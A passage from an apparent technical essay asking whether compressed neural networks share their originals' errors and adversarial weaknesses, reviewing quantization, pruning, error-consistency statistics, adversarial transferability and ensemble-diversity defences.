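| Original weight | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.62 | −0.620 | −0.62 | −0.62 |
| −0.11 | −0.108 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| 0.04 | 0.039 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| 0.27 | 0.268 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 0.88 | 0.880 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Sum: 0.46 | 0.459 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

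If all five inputs to these weights are 1, the network computes the sum in the last row. A decision that depends on whether the sum is above zero stays the same under all three roundings, but one that depends on whether it is above 0.48 changes at 4 bits. Rounding therefore mostly affects decisions where the sum was already close to the threshold.

Pruning would set the 0.04 to zero and leave the other four weights alone. Any further training of the surviving weights lets the network drift from the original, though perhaps not far. *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win* (2020) trained pruned networks from either starting weights inherited from the original or fresh random ones. Those with inherited weights ended up more than three times closer to the original pruned network than those with random weights, and learned similar functions to it.

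A third method simulates rounding during training. *A Tale of Two Models* (Hao, Awatramani and colleagues, 2022) explains that the network processes each example with rounded weights, but training updates the full-precision weights. The network learns weights that tolerate rounding. Engineers often start with a network that is already trained, in which case the result is still a derived copy.

In distillation, a small "student" network learns to reproduce the original's outputs, including its mistakes. The student can have a different architecture and start from random weights. Finally, engineers can train a low-precision network from scratch, so that it shares only the training data and perhaps the architecture with the original.

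| Method | What the small network takes from the original | Nearest equivalent in software |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding after training | Every weight, slightly altered | The same program with less precise arithmetic |
| Pruning and retraining | The larger weights, as a starting point | The same programmer deletes code and repairs the rest |
| Retraining with simulated rounding | Every weight, as a starting point | The same programmer adapts the program to less precise arithmetic |
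| Distillation | Its outputs | A new team told to match the old program |
| Training from scratch at low precision | Nothing directly | A new team with the same specification |

### Specifications, teams and algorithms

A neural network's training data and labels serve as its specification because they define which answers count as correct. A mislabelled photograph is like an error in the specification, and every network trained on it may learn the same mistake. The architecture roughly corresponds to the choice of algorithm. The random starting weights correspond to the team because they determine which of many possible networks training produces.

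The random seed affects a network's accuracy. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) trained 60,000 networks at each of four training lengths, changing only the seed. The task was CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Networks trained with the standard configuration averaged 94.42% accuracy, but some exceeded 95%. Nobody could commission 60,000 programs from human teams, so the "population of possible versions" in Eckhardt and Lee's model is much easier to observe for networks than for software.

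The comparison also suggests that changing the training data should make networks' errors differ more than changing the architecture does, since shared data can mislead every network just as a flawed specification can mislead every team. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) provides some support, reporting that two copies of one architecture trained on very different images generally shared fewer errors than two different architectures trained on the same images.

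### Adding inheritance to the difficulty model

Eckhardt and Lee's model requires each version to be a separate draw from a population, which a compressed copy is not. The formula below is not theirs, but it adds only one step to their derivation.

Let F be 1 if the original network fails on input x and 0 if it succeeds, and let C be the same for the compressed network. With the training data and architecture fixed, θF(x) and θC(x) are the probabilities, over all random starts, that the original and compressed networks fail on x.

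1. Fix an input x. By the definition of covariance, both networks fail on it with probability θF(x) × θC(x) + Cov(F, C given x).
2. Average over inputs. This gives P(both fail) = E[θF × θC] + E[Cov(F, C given x)].
3. Split the first average into a product and a covariance, as Littlewood and Miller did:

P(both fail) = E[θF] × E[θC] + Cov(θF, θC) + E[Cov(F, C given x)].

The first two terms come from Littlewood and Miller. The first is the rate that independence predicts, and the second is the contribution of shared difficulty. The third term, E[Cov(F, C given x)], is the contribution of inheritance.

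For a separately trained pair, inheritance contributes zero. Once we know the input, the outcome of one random start tells us nothing about the outcome of another. For a derived pair it is normally positive. If the original happened to learn a bad rule for some image, rounding its weights will usually preserve that rule, even if most other training runs would have avoided it. (It could be negative if someone deliberately retrained the copy on the original's mistakes.)

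Suppose every network fails on 10% of images, has a 50% chance of failing on each image in another 20%, and never fails on the rest. Each network then has an error rate of 20%.

| Pair | Independence | Shared difficulty | Inheritance | Both fail | Exactly one fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures fully independent | 4% | 0 | 0 | 4% | 32% |
| Separately trained | 4% | 11% | 0 | 15% | 10% |
| Copy that matches the original on nine in ten of the uncertain images | 4% | 11% | 4% | 19% | 2% |
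| Exact copy | 4% | 11% | 5% | 20% | 0 |

Most joint failures happen because some inputs are hard for both networks. The errors a compressed network inherits from the original can add only a few more, because two networks can't fail together more often than either one fails in total. Inheritance has a much larger effect on how often exactly one network fails. A designer needs to know that rate, because a correct answer from one network can expose an error in the other only when exactly one is wrong.

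### How much separately trained networks share

Image difficulty varies a great deal. In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) trained 13 variants of the image network ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, varying the random start, architecture, optimiser and other settings. The networks averaged 69% accuracy. All 13 were right on 48.2% of the 50,000 test images, and all 13 were wrong on 14.3%. If they had failed independently and every image had been equally hard, those figures would have been about 0.8% and practically zero.

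Meding and colleagues found that label errors amplified this pattern but did not cause it. They cite an estimate that about 6% of the test labels are wrong. When they removed the images that every network got right or every network got wrong, many pairs of networks agreed little more than chance would predict, as the difficulty model implies for separate training runs. The test is slightly circular because the networks' own answers determined which images they removed, but Meding and colleagues point out that two networks could still have agreed on the remaining images.

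They measured overlap with a statistic called error consistency, κ:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Here two networks agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. A κ of 0 means they agree no more than independence predicts, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images. Meding and colleagues found values around 0.7 whichever setting they changed. At 69% accuracy, a κ of 0.7 means both networks were wrong on about 25% of images, compared with about 10% if their failures were independent. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which had earlier compared 16 standard image networks, reports a maximum κ of 0.793 between two of them. It also reports that networks were more consistent with each other than people were.

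In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) compared 82 networks, mostly of similar accuracy, with a larger network called ResNet-50. Errors overlapped most when only the random start differed, less with a new architecture, less again with a new training objective, and least with new training data.

Combining ResNet-50 with a network trained on different data with a different objective raised accuracy from 76.5% to 83.4%, although the second network alone was slightly less accurate than ResNet-50.

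### A network and its 8-bit copy

Hao and colleagues made 8-bit copies of three image networks. For each network, their paper gives the number of images that either the original or the copy, but not both, got right. It doesn't give the total number of test images, but they started with 50,000 images and used 20,000 for training, which leaves 30,000. The published counts and percentages for all three networks fit that total.

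The original ResNet50 was wrong on 27.9% of 30,000 images, or about 8,370. The compressed copy got 925 of those right, so both were wrong on about 7,445 images, or 24.8%. The copy was also wrong on 1,510 images that the original got right.

| | ResNet50 | MobileNet | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wrong | 27.9% | 30.9% | 26.5% |
| 8-bit copy wrong | 29.9% | 32.6% | 29.0% |
| Exactly one wrong | 8.1% | 6.3% | 7.9% |
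| Both wrong | 24.8% | 28.6% | 23.8% |
| Both wrong if independent | 8.3% | 10.1% | 7.7% |
| Error consistency, κ | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

The original and compressed networks failed on the same image about three times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The compressed copies repeated 89% to 93% of the originals' errors. For ResNet50, the original was right on only about one in six of the images that the copy got wrong. Comparing the two networks' labels would expose those errors, plus any where both networks were wrong but gave different labels. The published counts don't show how many errors were of that second kind.

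More surprisingly, the ResNet50 copy was hardly closer to its original than some separately trained networks are to each other. Its κ was 0.80, just above the maximum of 0.793 in *Beyond accuracy*, though clearly above the value of about 0.7 that Meding and colleagues found. The comparison is rough because the three studies used different networks.

One likely reason is retraining. Besides rounding the weights, Hao and colleagues trained the copy for two passes through the 20,000 training images with simulated rounding. They noticed that further passes made it disagree more with the original without improving its accuracy. We can't tell from a single pair how much of the overlap in errors the copy inherited and how much comes from some images being hard for networks in general. Separating the two would require training the original many times from scratch, compressing each network, and comparing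 each copy with its own original and with the other originals.

### Which images change

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, came close to that design. They trained 30 networks for each kind of compression and took the most common label each group gave an image. They counted an image as affected by compression if the compressed and uncompressed groups' labels differed. Using the most common of 30 labels removes much of the random variation between training runs, so this measures whether compression changes which images are hard, not whether a compressed copy inherits the errors of the network it came from. The pruned networks also started from fresh random weights, so they weren't copies of the uncompressed networks.

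| Compression | Average accuracy | Images affected, out of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – |
| Rounding to 16 bits | 76.65% | 2,019 |
| Rounding to 8 bits, fixed-point | 76.46% | 2,093 |
| Pruning 30% of weights | 76.46% | 1,819 |
| Pruning 50% | 75.87% | 2,193 |
| Pruning 70% | 75.02% | 3,073 |
| Pruning 90% | 72.60% | 5,136 |

Rounding to 16 bits hardly changes a network, yet it appears to affect 2,019 images, so about 2,000 images would probably differ by chance between two groups of 30 networks. If so, 8-bit rounding and mild pruning left image difficulty almost unchanged, while heavy pruning clearly altered it.

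The affected images were already hard for uncompressed networks, which classified 39.8% of them correctly, compared with 81.2% of the others. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to examine 1,230 images without telling them which were affected. Participants judged the label wrong or inadequate for 20% of affected images and 9% of the rest. They found several objects in 59% of affected images and 40% of the rest. They said 44% of affected images required a choice between closely related classes, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the rest. Blur and similar defects were equally common in both groups. Many of the affected images resemble an ambiguous specification, where more than one answer is reasonable.

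Pruned networks also did worse on artificially damaged pictures. At 90% pruning, one kind of added noise reduced accuracy by 40% relative to the uncompressed network, while a change in brightness reduced it by 8%. A heavily pruned network thus makes some errors of its own, and in most cases where the two networks differ, the original is right and the pruned network is wrong.

### Compressed language models

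Multiple-choice tests give more detail because they can show whether two models choose the same wrong answer. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with compressed copies on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Under the harshest 4-bit method tested, the copy of the largest Llama 2 model changed 5.0% of the original's correct answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. It therefore repeated about 87% of the original's wrong answers.

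Wrong answers changed more often because the model's top option had a smaller lead over the second. The lead averaged 0.43 in probability when the top option was wrong and 0.76 when it was right. This also explains why accuracy can stay the same while many answers change. A larger share of wrong answers than of correct ones changes, and enough of the wrong answers become correct to offset the correct answers that become wrong.

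The number of bits doesn't reliably predict how much a compressed copy differs from the original. For the 34-billion-weight Yi model, one 4-bit method changed 3.4% of correct answers, but an 8-bit method called SmoothQuant changed 36.4%. The model's size also affects how much a copy differs. Khan and T compressed two very small models by plain rounding, tested them on 8,398 questions, and compared each coarser copy with the 8-bit one.

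| Bits per weight | 0.6-billion model: accuracy | Answers changed | 1.7-billion model: accuracy | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 49.5% | – | 67.5% | – |
| 6 | 49.8% | 15.8% | 67.6% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 47.3% | 32.4% | 65.1% | 18.5% |
| 4 (groups of 32) | 39.6% | 44.0% | 60.8% | 27.8% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 74.3% | Not tested | Not tested |

At 6 bits, nearly one in six of the smaller model's answers changed, but its accuracy did not fall. At 3 bits, its accuracy was no better than chance. Larger systems can be much more stable. *Before the Flip* (Saha, Dipta and colleagues, 2026) found that 4-bit rounding changed only 265 of 9,000 answers, about 3%, from a model that answers questions about images.

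Some published figures overstate the differences. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 6-bit copy of the Mistral model and its original were both right on 68.2% of one set of questions, and concludes that 31.8% of decisions flipped. But the 31.8% includes questions that both got wrong. The paper's accuracy figures imply that the original alone was right on 12.6% and the copy alone on 2.8%, so correctness changed on 15.4%. Even this may be too high, because the 8-bit copies were no closer to the originals than the 4-bit ones, which suggests that the researchers tested the originals under different conditions from the copies.

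### Does a changed answer carry new information?

A compressed copy that often disagrees with the original could still add little help in finding errors, if it disagrees only where the original already has low confidence. Khan and T tested this by using disagreement between the 8-bit and 6-bit copies to predict the 8-bit copy's errors. They scored each predictor by how often it ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the smaller model, disagreement scored 0.684, while the spread of the 8-bit copy's own probabilities, which needs no second copy, scored 0.682. Combining disagreement with measures of the 8-bit copy's confidence raised the score to only 0.691.

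Asking the same 8-bit copy again with the answer options reordered worked better, at 0.732. Adding random noise to the weights was also about as informative as 4-bit rounding when the noise was as large as the rounding error.

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found the same resemblance to noise on a larger scale. The study covers 802 altered copies of 19 models, made by nine methods that include rounding, pruning, removing whole layers and adding random noise. For each word, Felicio measured total variation, the amount of probability that moved from some possible next words to others. The share of words on which the model's first choice changed was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. When Felicio held constant a related measure of how far a copy had moved from the original, the nine methods changed the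 same number of choices to within 5.5%. Near a tie, compression narrowed the leading word's lead about as often as it widened it.

These compression methods may differ in how far the compressed network departs from the original, but they mostly disturb close decisions the way random noise would. Choosing a different compression method is therefore unlike choosing a different algorithm.

Separately built language models also share errors, though usually less completely than a compressed model and its original. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on MMLU. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. The figure was 97% for two related Llama models, one of which added vision to the same underlying language model. The 87% for the compressed Llama 2 model is a stricter measure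 because it also counts a question as a mismatch when the copy answered correctly.

The overlap in errors depends heavily on the models and the questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports results for four pairs of models on difficult science questions. When at least one model in a pair was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer 2% to 47% of the time, depending on the pair.

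### Searching for disagreements

A compressed network can look almost identical to its original on a test set. In *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe a small CIFAR-10 network whose 8-bit copy gave a different label for only 62 of 10,000 test images. For a handwritten-digit network, the number was five. By comparison, some CIFAR-10 networks that differ only in their random seed have accuracies more than a percentage point apart, so they must disagree on more than 100 test images.

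Tian and colleagues built a program called DFLARE to find disagreements outside the test set. It starts with an image on which the two networks agree and makes one small change at a time. It favours changes that push the networks' outputs further apart or produce new outputs, and stops when the labels differ. It needs only the networks' output probabilities, not their weights.

DFLARE searched for disagreements between original networks and versions compressed by pruning, quantization and distillation. Across 21 pairs, it found one from every starting image. It took about 25 queries and half a second on average, while an earlier search program needed more than 3,600 queries and often failed on ImageNet. Disagreements are therefore easy to find by starting from ordinary images, though they are rare among those images themselves. The results reveal little about shared failures, because the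 search looks only for inputs on which the networks disagree and ignores those on which both are wrong.

Tian and colleagues then used the inputs they had found to train a small corrector that adjusts the compressed network's output to match the original's label. It removed up to 48% of the disagreements. This helps engineers who want a faithful copy, but a two-version system would need those disagreements to detect errors.

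## Do separately trained networks share adversarial weaknesses?

Separately trained networks often share adversarial weaknesses, but how often depends on both the attack and the networks. An attacker who can't see inside a system can train their own network on similar data, alter an image until it fools that network, and submit it to the system. In experiments where the networks differed only in their random start, the share of altered images that fooled a second network ranged from 8% to nearly the share that fooled the first.

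A compressed network should be judged against a network trained separately from the original. If attacks on the original transfer to the compressed network no more often than to the separately trained one, inheriting the original's weights has not made it more vulnerable to those attacks.

Researchers have attributed transfer to the similar, nearly linear functions that networks learn, the large number of changes that fool each network, and fragile patterns in the training data. These explanations are largely compatible.

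### Similar, nearly linear functions

The oldest of the three comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that a network behaves almost linearly near any given image, so the effects of many small pixel changes simply add up. Suppose an image has n pixel values, the weights on them have an average size of m, and the attacker moves every value by ε in whichever direction does the most damage. The output then shifts by

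ε × m × n.

Each change can be too small to see, but the combined effect on the output grows with the size of the image. A handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 values, while a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000. With weights of the same average size, the same ε would shift the output about 190 times as far for the photograph.

Attacks would transfer between networks if training on the same task gave them similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that all such networks resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. To test this, they attacked a deep network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and showed the altered images to a linear classifier and a radial basis function network. The latter responds to how close an image is to a stored example and is much less linear. When the deep network and the linear classifier were both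 wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The figure for the radial basis function network was 54.3%, which fits the theory but is still far above the roughly 11% expected from random wrong answers. The researchers accepted that linearity did not explain every shared mistake.

They also trained 12 digit networks that differed only in the random choices made during training, and averaged their outputs. Images altered to fool just one of the 12 made the average wrong 87.9% of the time. Attacking all 12 together raised this only to 91.1%, so the other 11 networks gave almost no protection. However, the attacks could make large changes, up to a quarter of the range from black to white.

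*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) applied a statistical test much like Knight and Leveson's. It compared the directions in which pixel changes increased the error of networks with different architectures, and rejected independence with p-values below one in 100,000. Like Knight and Leveson's z, these p-values rule out chance but do not measure the strength of the dependence.

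The evidence for linearity is mixed. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that later work did not find the proposed alignment between attacks and weights in networks trained on ImageNet. But *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2020) removed the non-linear steps from the later layers of the attacker's network, and the adversarial examples it produced then transferred better.

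### Many directions that fool both networks

An attack can transfer even if the two networks' most damaging directions are not closely aligned. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, counted how many mutually perpendicular directions of change fool a network. Moving along the gradient, the direction in which the network's error rises fastest, has the greatest effect. If a fraction α of that effect is enough to cause a mistake, the number of perpendicular directions that each suffice is

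k = 1/α², rounded down,

up to the number of pixel values. If a fifth of the full effect is enough, there are 25 such directions. The more there are, the more likely it is that two networks have some in common.

For one simple MNIST network, the researchers found an average of 44 directions, 25 of which also fooled a second, deeper network. Random combinations of these directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time. The overlap was much smaller between two convolutional networks, which engineers use more often for images. Only about two of 15 directions transferred, although random combinations still fooled the second network 63% of the time.

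Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far an image had to move before a network changed its answer. In the direction of an attack, this distance averaged 1.64, and the points where two networks changed their answers were only 0.32 apart. An attack of size 5 therefore went well past both points.

Two models can both be vulnerable without sharing weaknesses, though. The same researchers built a variant of MNIST on which attacks failed to transfer between a linear and a quadratic model. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018) proved that accurate classifiers of similar data are often vulnerable to attacks in a common direction, but only for linear classifiers and two-layer networks. Even among these models, attacks could transfer from one to another but not back. *PubDef* (2023) took a few CIFAR-10 images and examined 264 adversarial examples made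 from each. It found some evidence that the examples lay in a small set of directions, but only when the attacked networks had already learned to resist adversarial examples.

### Fragile patterns in the data

Neither account explains why networks should learn similar functions in the first place. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced the similarity to the training data. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they call a feature f useful if it tends to match the label:

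E[y × f(x)] > 0.

The feature is robust if it still tends to match after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y × f(x + δ)] > 0.

A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. An example might be a faint texture slightly more common in pictures of cats. Ordinary training rewards a network for using it, and an attacker can reverse it without visibly changing the picture.

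To show that such features carry information, Ilyas and colleagues assigned each CIFAR-10 photograph a new class and altered it slightly until a trained network chose that class. They then trained new networks on the altered images with the new labels, which looked wrong to a person. When the new classes were chosen at random, the new network classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly. When they followed a fixed rule, so that a network relying on what a person can see would always answer wrongly, the new network still scored 43.7%. Guessing would score 10%, and a normally trained network scored 95.3%.

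"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested transfer by training five architectures on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned the most from these images. Five architectures is a small sample, but the result fits the idea that attacks transfer when networks rely on the same fragile patterns. In software terms, this shared reliance would come from a flaw in the specification.

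Other researchers found exceptions, which Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. Gabriel Goh showed that visible features account for a small part of the accuracy in the random version of the experiment. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer and could not teach a new network anything useful, so not all adversarial examples come from predictive patterns. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that networks share robust features even more than fragile ones. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) and *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) attribute adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another.

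### When only the random start differs

In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) trained one network and 100 targets with the same architecture and data, then tested whether attacks made against the first network also fooled the targets. On MNIST, only 8% of attempts fooled a target. On CIFAR-10, 36% did, and in 23% of attempts the target gave the same wrong label as the attacked network. So in about a third of the successful CIFAR-10 transfers, the two networks gave different labels, and comparing them would have revealed a problem.

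These rates are low partly because the attack stopped just after the first network changed its answer. The study of 12 digit-recognition networks suggests that an attacker can raise them by accepting a more visible change.

Transfer also depended heavily on the image. On MNIST, an adversarial example fooled an average of 8% of the 100 targets, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points across examples. By Eckhardt and Lee's formula, the probability that an example fools two randomly chosen targets is 0.08² + 0.18², or about 0.039, which is six times the 0.0064 expected if the targets failed independently. An example that fools one target has almost a 50% chance of fooling another. Separately trained networks therefore tend to be fooled by the same adversarial examples, just as separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs in ordinary use.

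Katzir and Elovici conclude that transfer is too unpredictable to be much of a threat when the attacker can't risk a failed attempt. A defender who faces repeated attempts or larger changes to the inputs can't rely on this. The paper's results also show that an unfamiliar design can be weak. The MNIST attacks fooled random forests, a different type of classifier built from decision trees, 74% of the time.

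### Changing the data or the architecture

Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, varied data and architecture separately. They scored each target network by how often it ranked a randomly chosen diseased image above a healthy one, so a score below 0.5 means the attack reversed most of the rankings.

| Attacker's network, compared with the target | Eye photographs | Chest X-rays | Tissue slides |
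|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same architecture, same data | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same architecture, different data | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Different architecture, same data | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different architecture, different data | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

Changing either the architecture or the training data weakened the attack on all three tasks. A new architecture weakened it more than new data did on X-rays and tissue slides, and about equally on eye photographs. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues, by contrast, found that new data did the most to make networks' ordinary errors differ. A likely reason is that Bortsova and colleagues drew their "different" data from the same collection, which would contain the same fragile patterns.

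The size of the change mattered too. On eye photographs, quadrupling the permitted change lowered the score under one attack from 0.56 to 0.32.

In *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) kept the architecture fixed and varied the share of training images that two networks had in common from none to all. Attacks transferred more successfully with greater overlap on two sets of photographs, CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, with correlations of about 0.8. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.43, which the researchers could not explain. They also varied how many classes the networks shared, which may have obscured the effect of shared images.

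Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022) made the broadest comparison of architectures in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*. They attacked 69 ImageNet networks of similar accuracy and tested each attack on the other networks. Of 13 design features, the best predictor of how well attacks transferred was the basic type of network, such as a convolutional network or a transformer, which compares distant parts of an image directly. The design of the first layer mattered about as much as other standard components, while some changes made for efficiency hardly mattered. A compressed network normally keeps the original's type and first layer, so it lacks the differences that most limited transfer.

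### A shared starting point

Bortsova and colleagues also compared networks that started from random weights with networks pretrained on ImageNet. This comparison is closer to that of a derived pair, though a compressed network starts from the original's finished weights.

When both networks had the same architecture and ImageNet training, an attack on one lowered the other's score on eye photographs from 0.94 to 0.00, so every ranking was wrong. When both started from random weights, the score fell from 0.86 to 0.44. The drop on X-rays was also larger with ImageNet training, but the difference was smaller. On tissue slides, the drop was larger with random starts, and ImageNet training had not improved accuracy there.

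The shared weights were probably not the only cause. Two networks with different architectures can't start with the same weights, yet ImageNet training still made attacks transfer better between them on eye photographs and X-rays. Learning from ImageNet must have made the networks more alike.

### Different inside, alike from outside

Separately trained networks can differ greatly in their internal calculations and still share adversarial examples. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) trained ten CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their random seed, then looked for a single change that would make a network classify 20 images of one class as another. Changes to the pixels worked almost as well on new networks as on the attacked ones, but changes to the numbers inside a network rarely worked on the others. The pixel changes could be very large,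 which probably explains why they transferred better than Katzir and Elovici's.

The researchers explain the contrast using two networks that compute exactly the same function but arrange their internal values differently. Any altered image has the same effect on both. But if the second network's arrangement is a random rotation of the first's, an internal change that works on the first keeps on average only about √(2/(πH)) of its effect on the second, where H is the number of internal values. For 512 values, that is about 3.5%. Internal diversity therefore does little to protect a system whose attacker controls the input, much as different faults in two programs don't help if both programs fail on the same input.

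Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. Attacks written as text can transfer between models, but changes to a model's internal numbers mostly do not, unless the two models' representations closely match. When they tested text attacks on models that handle both text and images, success on new models ranged from 0% to 100%. Attacks tended to work better when the models shared an underlying language model. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) also attributes transfer between language models to similar internal representations. Mild rounding should leave a compressed copy's representations close to the original's, so the copy may lack even the internal differences that separate training produces.

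### Hardening can make networks more alike

The standard defence is adversarial training, which trains a network to classify adversarial examples correctly. It makes each network harder to fool, but the remaining weaknesses may be more widely shared. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that attacks made on adversarially trained networks transferred better than those made on ordinary networks, both within and between convolutional networks and transformers. The attacks made on adversarially trained networks lowered accuracy to 9% among convolutional networks and 12% among transformers.

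*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared which parts of an input different networks are sensitive to. The similarity was near zero between ordinary networks but consistently positive between adversarially trained ones, even when their architectures differed. Among the adversarially trained networks, a basic attack transferred about as well as one designed to transfer. Adversarially training both networks in a pair therefore makes each more reliable but the pair less diverse, as running the same tests on every version does in software.

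### Training networks to have different weaknesses

Some researchers have tried to reduce transfer by training several networks together. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) introduced adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), which rewards the networks for ranking the wrong answers differently while they all still favour the right one. The paper reported much less transfer between the networks and better resistance to attack for the group.

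The resistance disappeared under stronger attacks. The original attacks had taken only ten steps. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) tested an ADP group that had scored 48% on attacked CIFAR-10 images. Tripling the step size lowered its accuracy to 26%, and taking 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Repeating the attack and adding a different one lowered it to zero.

The same paper tested a method in which each network learns a different way of dividing the classes into two groups, and the combined answers identify the class. The method's accuracy under attack fell from a reported 57% to below 5%. A vote among three networks of different numerical precision was only 1.5% accurate under attack.

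Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, targeted shared weaknesses more precisely. For example, they might alter a photograph of a truck slightly until one network's internal response nearly matches its response to a frog. They then train the other networks to label the altered picture as a truck, and repeat this for each network in turn. They report that this nearly eliminated the transfer of attacks between the networks, and that earlier methods, including ADP, had not done enough to prevent it. This assessment comes from the method's own developers, as did the first favourable results for ADP.

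*TRS* (2021) criticises both methods for lacking a theory of when attacks transfer. It trains networks to have different gradients and to be smooth, meaning that their gradients change little as the image changes. Without smoothness, gradients that differ at the original image could become similar a short distance away, so the initial difference would give little guarantee against transfer. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) later found that gradient similarity and the smoothness of the attacker's network were both strongly correlated with successful transfer.

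These methods resemble forced diversity in software. ADP makes the networks differ in something easy to measure and relies on their weaknesses differing as a result, as a manager does by requiring different programming languages. DVERGE generates inputs that defeat one network and trains the others to handle them, which few software projects can do. This comes close to producing the negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller described.

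But their model doesn't cover an attacker who searches for inputs that fool every network at once. Suppose two networks have perpendicular gradients of equal strength, so a small step along one gradient has no effect on the other network. A step of the same size halfway between the two gradients has 1/√2, or 71%, of the effect on each network that a step along its own gradient would have. For three networks, the figure is 58%. The digit networks that Tramèr and colleagues measured changed their answers after a move of about 1.64, and the attacks had a size of 5, so losing 29% of the effect would have protected few of them. Low transfer therefore protects mainly against an attacker who targets one network and doesn't know about the other.

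## Does an input that fools one of the pair fool the other?

An input that fools the original network usually fools its compressed copy too, if the attacker changes the input slightly more than is needed to fool the original. In the clearest test, a strong attack reduced an original network's accuracy to 7% and its 8-bit copy's to 10%. An attack that stopped as soon as the original changed its answer left the same copy 78% accurate.

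Published studies disagree about how well attacks transfer between compressed and uncompressed networks. They used attacks of very different strengths, and some probably compared separately trained networks instead of a network and its compressed copy.

### Attacks from the original to the copy and back

Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2020), in *To Compress or Not to Compress*, tested both directions because each matches a realistic threat. A company might compress a public network for use in a cheap device, and an attacker could then study the original. Or it might keep the original private and sell devices that contain the compressed network, so an attacker could study only the compressed version.

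They used two small networks. LeNet5 has 431,000 weights and classified 99.36% of MNIST digits correctly. CifarNet has 1.3 million weights and classified 85.93% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. The researchers pruned or quantized each trained network and then retrained it for at least 300 passes through the data, whereas Hao and colleagues retrained their 8-bit copies for only two. Quantization covered both the weights and the activations, which are the values a network computes between its layers.

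Attacks transferred in both directions under moderate compression. Above 8 bits, the number of bits made almost no difference. At 4 bits, transfer generally weakened slightly in both directions, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to clipping. Their 4-bit format has only one bit for the whole-number part, so it cuts large values down to a common maximum. An attacker who studies the 4-bit network can't tell which of the clipped weights were largest in the original, so they choose the most damaging pixels less accurately. Attacks designed on the original were also slightly less effective against pruned copies that had just enough weights left to keep their accuracy.

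Zhao and colleagues contradict themselves about attacks made on heavily pruned networks. They write in their summary of the pruning results that these attacks transfer less well to the original network, but in their conclusion that the attacks work effectively against it. Their description of the accuracy curves supports the summary. At the most extreme pruning, one curve rises while the pruned network's accuracy on ordinary images collapses. A network that can no longer classify ordinary images would hardly improve on attacked ones, so the rising curve must show the original network's accuracy on the attacked images. The caption and the main text swap the labels of two curves, which may have caused the contradiction. This matters little in practice, since few people would deploy a network as inaccurate as the pruned one.

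### What counts as a high rate of transfer?

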